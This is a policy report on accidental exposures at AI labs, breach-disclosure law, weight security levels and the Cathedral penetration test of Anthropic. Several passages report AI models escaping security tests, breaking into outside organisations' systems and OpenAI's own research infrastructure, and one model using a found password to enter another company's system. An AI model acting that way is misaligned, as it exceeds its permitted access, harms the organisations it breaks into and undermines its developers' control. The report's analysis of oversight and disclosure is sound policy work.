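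Unconfirmed reports in April suggested that the attackers had obtained datasets and details of secret projects from some of Mercor's customers. Mercor privately gave each customer the findings that concerned it. The labs may therefore know what they lost, but outsiders can rely only on Mercor's claim that the losses were very small.

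## Which exposures must be disclosed, and to whom

No general law makes a company announce the loss of business secrets, so Mercor could tell its customers privately what they had lost. The laws that do require disclosure protect personal data, investors or public safety, and a valuable file can fall outside all of them.

The GDPR's thresholds decided who should have heard about the ChatGPT bug of March 2023. These are the main duties outside the GDPR:

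| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's breach law | An outsider acquires certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days after discovery | The people affected, plus the attorney general if there are more than 500 |
| New York's breach law | An outsider views or acquires certain personal data | 30 days after discovery | The people affected and several state agencies |
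| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public, through an SEC filing |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the urgent cases |
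| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident involving a leading model | 72 hours after the company determines that one happened | New York State |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of model weights | Five days after the company learns of its model's involvement | The AI Office |

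### State laws on personal data

All fifty US states have a breach notification law, and each protects that state's residents wherever the company is based. California's law covers a person's name combined with something sensitive, such as a Social Security number, medical information or a card number with any code needed to use it. It also covers an email address with the password that opens the account.

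Much of what AI companies have exposed is not on this list, including the names and email addresses stolen from Mixpanel and the last four digits of card numbers, the only card digits the ChatGPT bug revealed. A named user's conversation about a diagnosis probably counts, but one about an affair does not, even though the user might find its exposure more damaging.

The California duty also applies only if an unauthorised person acquired the data or the company reasonably believes that someone did, so leaving a database open does not trigger it by itself. This favours companies that keep poor logs, because a company with no record of visitors has less reason to believe that anyone took data. New York's law is stricter because it also covers data that somebody only viewed.

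A security researcher who acquires exposed data can also trigger the duty to notify, because California exempts good-faith acquisition only by a company's own employees and agents. When Harry copied a million messages from Chat & Ask AI, that was arguably an acquisition by an unauthorised person, and any message containing the listed kinds of data might have required a notice.

New York makes an exception for accidents. A company does not have to tell the people affected if someone with permission to see the data disclosed it inadvertently and the company reasonably concludes that misuse is unlikely. It must write down its reasons and keep them for five years. If more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, it must also send its reasons to the attorney general within ten days. This seems a sensible compromise, because it spares people many worrying letters and still lets an official check the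 company's judgment.

When a supplier held the exposed data, California requires the supplier to tell the data's owner immediately, and the owner then tells the people affected. So Uber, not Fireworks, would normally write to Uber's drivers.

### The SEC rule on material incidents

Since December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required most companies that sell shares to the public to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K. The form must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company.

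The four-day deadline in *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* starts when the company decides that an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. A company that finds an open folder on 1 March and decides on Monday 9 March that it is material has until Friday 13 March to disclose it. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it has no fixed number of days to do so.

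When the SEC adopted the rule in July 2023, it explained that an accident can be an "unauthorized occurrence", the term used in its definition of a cybersecurity incident, even without confirmed malicious activity. Its example was a company that accidentally exposes customer data and so allows unauthorised access to it. The definition covers any information on the systems a company owns or uses, including source code, personal data and files held by a supplier.

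An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Where the consequences are still uncertain, US courts weigh how likely they are against how large they would be:

expected effect = probability × size

Claude Code was earning $2.5 billion a year when its source code leaked. If the leak had a 5% chance of costing Anthropic a tenth of that revenue, the expected loss would be $12.5 million a year. *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes* (van Ess, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the loss would be less than 0.1% of six months' revenue. The 5% chance and the one-tenth loss are invented, but the estimate would have to be far too low for the direct loss to look important. A company must also consider effects that are harder to quantify, such as lawsuits or damage to its reputation.

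Banking and securities groups want the SEC to abolish this rule. They argued in a petition, summarised by LexBlog, that it makes companies disclose too early and exposes them to lawsuits over incomplete first reports. The SEC collected responses on a page called *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. In April 2026, SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) repeated the request, so the rule was still in force then. There is no public sign that the SEC has repealed it since.

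SIFMA, which represents securities firms, says investors would still learn of material incidents through regular reports and another part of Form 8-K, Item 8.01. But Item 8.01 is voluntary, so it would work well for an incident that customers had already noticed and badly for an exposed folder that only the company and one researcher knew about. The objection about early reports is stronger, because the first account of an incident can be wrong, as Notion's experience with Fireworks showed. The present rule already allows for this by letting a company say it does not yet have some of the facts and amend its filing later.

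### California and New York's AI laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of critical safety incident. One is accessing, changing or removing a model's weights without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". The others are harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls.

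A stranger could therefore copy the weights of a lab's most capable model, and the lab would not have to report it to the Office of Emergency Services under the part of the law about weights unless somebody had been hurt. This is a strange threshold, because an early warning is meant to let somebody act before the harm, and by the time a stolen model has injured someone, the state can do little about the copy.

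SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights, and it prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about following it. If weights leaked because a lab had ignored its framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million even if the leak required no report.

New York's RAISE Act covered a wider range of incidents when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version listed the "inadvertent release" of model weights among the incidents a developer would have to report, if the release was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The signed version kept the shorter deadline of 72 hours but appears to have dropped the explicit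 mention of accidents. The original version was better on accidental exposures, because a lab can lose control of its weights without anyone stealing them.

### European rules on serious incidents

The EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk, in practice the largest models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights.

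The last of these could matter for data exposures, since the protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU. The definition requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, which would exclude an employee leaving a folder open. It is a much better fit for what happened in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents posted user images. It is doubtful that 53 images would be serious enough, but as agents handle more personal data, a single exposure could require a report under both the GDPR and the AI Act.

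The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten days for a death and within fifteen days for other serious harm. The code's examples of a serious cybersecurity breach include copying a model's weights out of the company, which counts even if nobody is injured.

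It is less clear whether a lab must report leaving weights on an open server if it cannot tell whether anyone copied them. The code uses the term "exfiltration", which suggests that the weights were actually copied. A cautious lab would report anyway, since the code also covers incidents in which the lab only suspects that its model was involved. But a lab that wanted to avoid reporting could again benefit from poor logs.

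Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies that sell software in the EU to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their software, or of a severe incident affecting its security. The Act probably covers Claude Code. The leak of its source code would not by itself have required a warning, but an attack using a flaw found in the leaked code would.

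In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to relax the GDPR's rules on reporting breaches. A company would have to notify the data protection authority only if a breach was likely to cause a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The current rules apply unless the European Parliament and the EU's member governments approve the proposal.

OpenAI judged the risk from the March 2023 ChatGPT bug to be low, so under the proposed rule it would not have had to notify any authority, and the Garante could not have fined it for failing to do so. Authorities would receive fewer reports of trivial mistakes, such as a misdirected email. They would also lose the chance to disagree with a company's own assessment, which matters most for chatbot conversations, because their severity is hard to score.

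### The cases set against the duties

Many of the exposures happened before these rules existed or at companies the rules did not cover. The table below therefore treats each one as if it had happened in December 2026 at a large AI developer with users in Europe and shares listed in the United States. Judgments about materiality are estimates, since the company itself would know much more about the consequences.

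| Exposure | Personal data laws | SEC rule | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | GDPR notice; probably nothing under state laws | Probably not material | No report |
| Microsoft's storage link | Possible notices to employees whose passwords and messages were in the backups | Probably not material | No report |
| DeepSeek's database | GDPR notice likely; state laws depend on what users typed | Possibly material | No report |
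| xAI's keys | No notice | Probably not material | No report |
| Shared conversations in search engines | Disputed, because the pages were open by design | Probably not material | No report |
| Claude Mythos drafts | No notice, except perhaps for the parental leave image | Arguable | No report |
| Claude Code source code | No notice | Arguable | No report |
| Scale AI's documents | Depends on whether they identified people | Arguable for Scale, less so for its clients | No report |
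| Mixpanel theft | GDPR notice; probably nothing under state laws | Probably not material | No report |
| Weights on an open server (imagined) | No notice | Very probably material | EU report within five days if someone copied them; in California, only if someone was hurt |

In Europe, leaked personal data generally triggers a duty to disclose, while leaked code, plans and safety documents generally do not. In the United States, the duty covers only listed categories of personal data, and several of the exposures that worried users most involved none of them. A publicly traded company there must also consider whether investors should know about leaked business secrets.

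The AI safety rules would not have required a report in any of the real cases. They are meant for catastrophes, so this is hardly a fault, but people who hear that California has a law on reporting AI incidents may assume it would have covered something like the Claude Code leak.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish much about their safety practices, but lets them redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or the public. If an unredacted safety document leaked, no law in the table would require the lab to tell anyone unless the leak would matter to investors.

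Contracts can require disclosure where the law does not. A company that holds a client's confidential material has usually promised to protect it and often to report its loss, so Scale may have had to warn Meta and Google promptly even though it had no duty to tell the public. The public does not normally see these contracts or the warnings sent under them.

### Anthropic's prospectus and the March leaks

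Anthropic was privately owned when it exposed the Mythos drafts and the Claude Code source, so the SEC rule did not apply. The rule began to apply when the company went public in November 2026. Anthropic must now judge whether each serious exposure is material, and its first annual report, due in 2027, must describe how it manages cybersecurity risks. The report must also address whether earlier incidents, which could include the March leaks, have materially affected the company or are reasonably likely to.

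Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nasdaq also has a rule that companies should consider a public announcement when rumours or unusual trading suggest that investors have learned of their plans from another source. A second leak like the Mythos drafts could therefore force Anthropic to confirm or correct the story quickly, whereas in March it could have declined to comment.

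Anthropic also had to tell investors about its risks before the sale. It submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026, two months after the leaks, and filed the public version on 26 October. Nolan reported that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks.

Van Ess, a specialist in online research, searched the public version for past problems by looking for sentences that begin "For example, in" and give a date. Van Ess found 14, several about the same event. The one for March 2026 is about a service outage and periods of poor performance. The examples van Ess lists do not include either leak.

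This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the prospectus omits the leaks. A lawyer could have described them without a date or started the sentence differently. Van Ess also quotes a sentence that begins differently, about a model that used a password it had found to get into another company's system.

Leaving the leaks out of the prospectus could be lawful. A prospectus has to cover what is material to investors, and the leaks may no longer have been material by October, because the Mythos model was public and Claude Code had kept its customers. The legal risk is in describing an event as a possibility when it has already happened.

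In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside apps read private profile details for about three years. It fixed the bug but did not disclose it. Google had kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it could not tell whose data the apps had read, though it estimated that up to 500,000 accounts might be affected. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October 2018, and Alphabet's share price fell.

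Investors sued Alphabet, and in 2021 a US appeals court allowed the main part of the case to continue. It held that a company may mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it knows that it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, more than a thousand times the €320,000 that the Garante wanted from OpenAI for failing to report a bug. Shareholder lawsuits may therefore give a listed AI company a stronger reason to disclose than privacy regulators do.

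Anthropic's lawyers seem to have been alert to the problem. Van Ess compared versions of the prospectus and found that on 9 October the company warned that it "may receive" a formal demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. By 26 October the company had updated the text to say that it had received the demand.

### The intrusion OpenAI kept to itself

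In July 2024, The New York Times reported that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The intruder took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and so did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

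The newspaper also reported that some employees worried that a country such as China could steal the technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety research, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to prevent such theft. OpenAI later dismissed Aschenbrenner, for reasons it said were unrelated, and disputed his description of its security.

OpenAI probably broke no disclosure law, and the same incident might not require a report even today. The intruder took no model weights and apparently none of the kinds of personal data that state laws protect, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have to consider the SEC rule only once it had sold shares to the public. By June 2026 it had filed confidentially to do so, according to CFO Dive.

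The case is a good argument for a wider duty to disclose, mainly because so much depended on OpenAI's opinion of the intruder. A company sees only its own systems. A government agency might have recognised the same person or methods from an intrusion elsewhere, and could have warned other labs whose employees discuss research on similar forums. OpenAI may have been right that the intruder was acting alone, but nobody outside the company had a chance to check for more than a year. A company is also badly placed to judge when silence is justified, since disclosure embarrasses it while much of the benefit goes to others.

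Opponents of wider disclosure duties worry first that officials would receive too many reports. Wiz found leaked keys at about two thirds of the AI companies it could examine. If each key required a report, many reports would describe mistakes that had been fixed within minutes. Similarly, in the first months of the SEC rule, companies used the new part of Form 8-K to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 a senior SEC official asked them to report those under Item 8.01 instead, so that investors could tell which incidents were material.

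Disclosure can also help attackers. If a lab announces that it left a server open and the repair is incomplete, as Anthropic's first repair of its website was, attackers learn where to look. Criminals have also used the disclosure rules to threaten victims. In November 2023 a ransomware group complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not reported the group's attack, evidently hoping to pressure the company to pay. The rule had not yet taken effect.

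The SEC rule deals with part of this problem by letting companies leave out technical details that would interfere with a repair. The US Attorney General can also delay a filing that would create a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

Writing a report is a small burden for a company the size of OpenAI, but not for a start-up with ten employees. The legal burden is larger. Anything a company writes in the first week after an exposure may appear in a lawsuit, so lawyers have to check every sentence while engineers are still working out what happened.

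These objections are strong against making every exposure public, but much weaker against a confidential report to a government office. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from public records requests and provides for anonymised yearly summaries. It could reasonably be extended to cover any loss of model weights or important unpublished research, by accident or theft, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would have included the 2023 intrusion, but probably not the Mythos drafts, which revealed plans but no methods. The Claude Code leak needed no confidential report because it was already public knowledge.

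### The reaction to AI agents breaking out of tests

The leaks of March 2026 led to one letter from a member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer. The official response was much larger in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of security tests and into other organisations' systems.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind an attack on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Within days, Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and other members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to CFO Dive, the bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a new undersecretary of commerce for AI security. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict a model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan called for hearings after Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July, arguing that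 AI safety could not run "on the honor system".

CFO Dive's description of the bill doesn't mention exposed user data, source code or product plans. The bill might cover leaked weights, depending on how it defines a critical safety incident. If Congress copied California's definition, the bill would have the same gap as California's law. A second bill, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm, but that power would be no use against a leak.

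*US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) reports that by 10 August none of the proposals had moved forward and President Trump had accused lawmakers of wanting to regulate the industry "out of business". That day, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic.

The letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), has 17 numbered questions. One asks what data the models accessed, kept or exposed. Others ask how often a model acted outside its authorised limits in the past year, how many of those events Anthropic disclosed to the authorities, the organisations affected or the public, and what internal rules it uses to decide when it must report an incident. The letter does not mention the Mythos drafts or the Claude Code source.

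Those questions about reporting rules would apply equally to an accidental exposure. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic, in its reply of 24 August, had ignored the question about how many such events it had disclosed and had not fully explained its rules for telling affected parties and the government. He set a new deadline of 15 September. Anthropic had no legal obligation to answer, because these were letters, not subpoenas.

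Casar also noted that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. This supports a wider reporting duty better than anything in the letters about national security, because one company's announcement led another to look for the same problem and find it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, as it did in 2023, the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into might still not know about the break-ins.

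SB 53 probably did not require that announcement. Nobody was reported hurt, and the law's provision on deceptive models applies only where the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring it, since it counts cyberattacks involving a signatory's model as serious cybersecurity breaches.

The FTC's October demand to Anthropic is broader than the letters or the bills. According to the prospectus, as quoted by van Ess, it concerns the company's "consumer protection, data protection, and privacy practices". That is broad enough to include the Claude conversations that appeared in search engines, though the FTC has not announced that it is examining them. The source code and the Mythos drafts fit that description less well because they contained little or nothing about consumers.

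The FTC has no general rule requiring companies to report breaches, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company might be deceiving users if it assured them that nobody had accessed their data when it only lacked evidence that anyone had. The demand is a request for information, not a finding that Anthropic did anything wrong.

The European Commission has asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, and Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. The investigations would reportedly concern the agents' escapes, not the leaks. But the AI Act requires companies to protect their largest models against theft and tampering, so the Commission could also ask about the security of the model weights. National data protection authorities would still be mainly responsible for exposed conversations.

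## What an exposure shows about the rest of a lab's security

Outsiders can rarely inspect how a lab protects its model weights, so they tend to judge it by the accidents they hear about. This table compares eleven of those accidents.

| Case | Cause | Who raised the alarm | Exposure window | Time to fix once told | Company's description | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug, 2023 | Software mixed up users | A user | Nine hours | About two hours | Bug in an open-source library | Fines in Italy (annulled) and South Korea |
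| Microsoft storage link, 2023 | Link opened too much | Wiz | Almost three years | Two days | No customer data exposed | Microsoft repaired its scanner |
| DeepSeek database, 2025 | No password | Wiz | Unknown | Prompt, according to Wiz | No known statement | Database closed |
| First xAI key, 2025 | Key in public code | GitGuardian | About two months | Under a day | No known statement | Key revoked |
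| Scale AI documents, 2025 | Links open to anyone | Business Insider | Unknown | Unknown | Under investigation | Public sharing switched off |
| ChatGPT shared conversations, 2025 | Optional search listing | Fast Company | Unknown | Days | Short-lived experiment | Option removed |
| Grok shared conversations, 2025 | Search engines could list shared pages | Forbes | Unknown | No known fix | No comment | No known change |
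| Anthropic website, March 2026 | Content open by default | Outside researchers and Fortune | About 13 days for the Mythos text | About a day, after an incomplete repair | Human error | Cybersecurity shares fell |
| Claude Code source, March 2026 | Debugging file in a release | Chaofan Shou | Unknown | Unknown | Packaging error, "not a security breach" | Copies, mistaken takedowns, a letter from Congress |
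| Claude shared conversations, July 2026 | Conflicting instructions to search engines | Reddit users | Unknown | Days for Google, but many links still worked | Working as intended | Google stopped listing them |
| Grok Build apps, November 2026 | Open default | Claroc | Unknown | Days, for staff apps only | Apps are private until published | Default apparently unchanged |

Outsiders reported the exposure in all eleven cases. Microsoft's own scanner had also found the storage link, but the company dismissed the result. Labs may catch other mistakes themselves, but a company that finds an open folder and quietly closes it will not appear in a table like this one.

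The exposures whose length is known lasted from nine hours to almost three years. Once a company heard about the problem, it usually closed access within two days. Repairs were least complete when the company thought its users had chosen to publish, as with Claude's shared conversations and the Grok Build apps.

### Does a careless website setting say anything about model weights?

An accidental exposure may point to weaknesses elsewhere in a lab's security, partly because the same managers decide how much time staff have for checks. A company that rushes its releases may also rush the work of protecting its models, and engineers take their habits with them when they change teams.

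Labs also do not always store weights in a separate, secure place. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own computers, though this would probably become rarer. Microsoft's storage link exposed backups of two employees' computers, and the same mistake could have exposed weights at a lab that kept them on such machines. Leaked credentials can also expose models. Wiz's survey found one token that gave access to about 1,000 private models.

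On the other hand, people who edit a website probably have no access to weights, and Anthropic's website content was stored on a supplier's system. A lab also has good reason to spend most of its security budget on files whose loss would be irreversible.

Weights are harder to publish by accident, too. The debugging file that revealed Claude Code's source was 59.8 megabytes, small enough to go unnoticed in a software package. The weights of a leading model probably take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, which makes them easier to guard. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which include measures to keep weights from non-state attackers. One of these measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days, and somebody might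 notice before it finished.

But high stakes do not guarantee careful checking. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking requests for help with biological weapons are among its most important safeguards. In August 2026, the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in them for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. The classifiers were off for 133 million chats by contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors were a much smaller group than the public, and the gap did not expose any weights.

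So a website mistake is weak evidence about how well a lab protects its model weights, and its strength depends on how many people, systems and routines the website and the weights share. It is better evidence about how a lab protects its research methods, which are spread across the documents, code and messages that tend to leak. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a few lines of code or a brief conversation can be enough. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the parts they need and storing those parts separately. The internal files in Anthropic's website system suggest that the company did not separate its material very strictly.

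### How much should one leak change an observer's mind?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, can give a rough estimate of how much an exposure shows about the rest of a lab's security. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab's weight security is weak, meaning that a well-organised criminal gang could copy the weights. The observer also believes that 40% of labs with weak weight security have an embarrassing public leak in a given year, compared with 25% of labs with strong weight security. When a leak happens, the rule is:

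new odds = old odds × (chance of a leak if security is weak ÷ chance of a leak if it is strong)

The old odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The ratio in brackets is 0.40 ÷ 0.25, or 1.6. Multiplying the two gives new odds of about 0.69, or a 41% chance that the weights are poorly protected.

If a second leak followed in the same week and the two were unrelated, the observer would multiply by 1.6 again and reach 52%. But leaks a few days apart often share a cause, such as a rushed launch or a habit of publishing every file that nobody has excluded. In that case, a second leak is quite likely after the first, even at a lab that guards its weights well. If the chance of a second leak is 55% at a weak lab and 50% at a strong one, the ratio is only 1.1.

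| What the observer has seen | Combined ratio | Chance that weight security is weak |
|---|---|---|
| No leak yet | 1 | 30% |
| One leak | 1.6 | 41% |
| Two leaks with a shared cause | 1.76 | 43% |
| Two unrelated leaks | 2.56 | 52% |

A second leak adds no evidence about a lab's security if a single mistake made both leaks certain, but it counts as separate evidence if the two had unrelated causes. Anthropic's two leaks of March 2026 probably fall between these cases, because they happened in different systems that were both open by default.

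A mistake repeated after a warning is more worrying than two leaks in one week, because the people who guard model weights also have to act on warnings. Anthropic had reportedly exposed Claude Code's source twice before March 2026. A third leak of the same kind shows that the company had not properly fixed a known weakness.

The answer depends mostly on the ratio the observer chooses. If a separate team with its own rules guards the weights, the ratio for one leak might be 1.1, which would raise the chance only from 30% to 32%. If the same few people run everything, the ratio might be 3, which would raise the chance to 56%, still well short of proof.

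### Why counting leaks is misleading

Anthropic and xAI each appear three times in the table of cases, OpenAI appears twice and Google not at all, but these counts are not a ranking of their security.

More outsiders look for exposed data at famous companies. Wiz examined DeepSeek because its new model had made it famous. If a famous company and an obscure one each make ten mistakes a year, and outsiders find 60% of them at the famous company and 10% at the obscure one, the public will hear about six leaks at the first and one at the second.

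Companies that release more software have more chances to get a release wrong. If one release in 700 contains a file that should have stayed private, a team that ships every day will leak about once every two years, while an equally careful team that ships once a month will leak about once every 58 years.

Many exposures never become public. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI stayed secret for more than a year, and the law would probably not have required a report. A lab that discloses its mistakes can therefore look worse than one that hides them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi called Anthropic's August disclosures a "moderately positive update overall", having expected mistakes at least as bad but not expected the company to reveal them all. That judgment assumed Anthropic had not left out the worst. This reading is sensible, because labs will admit less if outsiders treat every admission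 as a scandal.

It is fairer to compare companies by how they respond to leaks than by how often they leak, because a company's fame has less effect on its response. Anthropic was better than xAI at receiving reports from outsiders, though Anthropic's first repair of its website was incomplete.

### How well do labs protect their weights?

Direct evidence of how well labs protect their model weights is scarce, but a common scale exists for rating that protection. In a 2024 RAND study, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels according to the attackers a lab could probably stop. They also identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each.

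| Level | Attackers a lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

The top level is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for reaching it, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

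An open database would fail even the lowest level of this scale, since an amateur can read it. The debate about model weights is mostly about levels 3 to 5. A lab could prevent every kind of accident in the table and still be unable to stop a government from stealing its weights.

Anthropic concedes that it could not reliably stop attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that use chains of previously unknown flaws. Its August 2026 risk report described both as "out of scope" for its safeguards, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The company acknowledged that this was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and added that no other leading developer did enough either.

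On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both companies below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both labs, also said that neither fully met SL3. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report.

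Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but the true level could be either higher or lower, because an outside assessor can miss internal weaknesses as well as controls. SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic leaves the more sophisticated ones out of scope, which fits a rating just below SL3.

The two sides therefore agree that a capable government could probably take the weights, but disagree about whether organised criminals could. Anthropic has already conceded the point about governments, so an accidental leak can shift opinion only about criminals.

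OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models that attacked Hugging Face during internal security tests had also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This is a more direct sign of trouble than any website leak. Getting into research systems is not the same as copying weights, but those systems are much closer to the weights than a company blog is.

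Anthropic also lost control of access to one of its most restricted models. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and included Claude Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. As in many of the accidents, an outsider noticed the problem after weeks and the company then fixed it quickly.

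Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security did not match what they say about the dangers of their models. The cost is probably one reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting research methods from the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A lab that adopted all these measures would probably work more slowly than its rivals, which is an argument for imposing the same rules on all labs.

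### The Cathedral test

On 26 October 2026 The Washington Post, which had seen a draft of a report by a start-up called Cathedral, reported that the start-up had got into Anthropic's internal systems. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral wrote that its AI agents needed less than 12 hours to find routes to meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and internal Slack messages, some of which discussed Anthropic's advanced models.

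The agents used flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure in the headlines excludes this earlier part of the test, which Anthropic passed.

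Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems. The systems held business contact details for some customers and partners, and basic user account records. Anthropic said that the agents did not reach source code, model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us." The spokesperson added that Anthropic had cut off access the same day. This is better than in the accidents, where outsiders noticed first. But "some" implies that the monitoring missed the rest, and the statement does not make clear how long the agents had been inside by then.

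Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the flaws, but it accused Cathedral of breaking the bug bounty programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, nobody can rely on Cathedral's report for a full list of what the agents opened, and the assurance about weights and conversations depends on Anthropic's own logs.

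The repair was more thorough than the first repair of Anthropic's website. Anthropic informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

Cathedral had an obvious interest in a dramatic result. It sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, has contracts with at least three federal agencies, and has raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation. Co-founder Gavin Kliger was previously the Pentagon's chief data officer and was reportedly involved in its dispute with Anthropic. These interests are a reason to discount Cathedral's broader conclusions about the country's defences, but they matter less for the central facts, because Anthropic confirmed the access.

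The Washington Post also asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, to review the draft. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He considered the risk from connected outside software common and hard to manage, but thought Anthropic could have done better. His judgment seems about right, and it fits Anthropic's other problems with suppliers and contractors.

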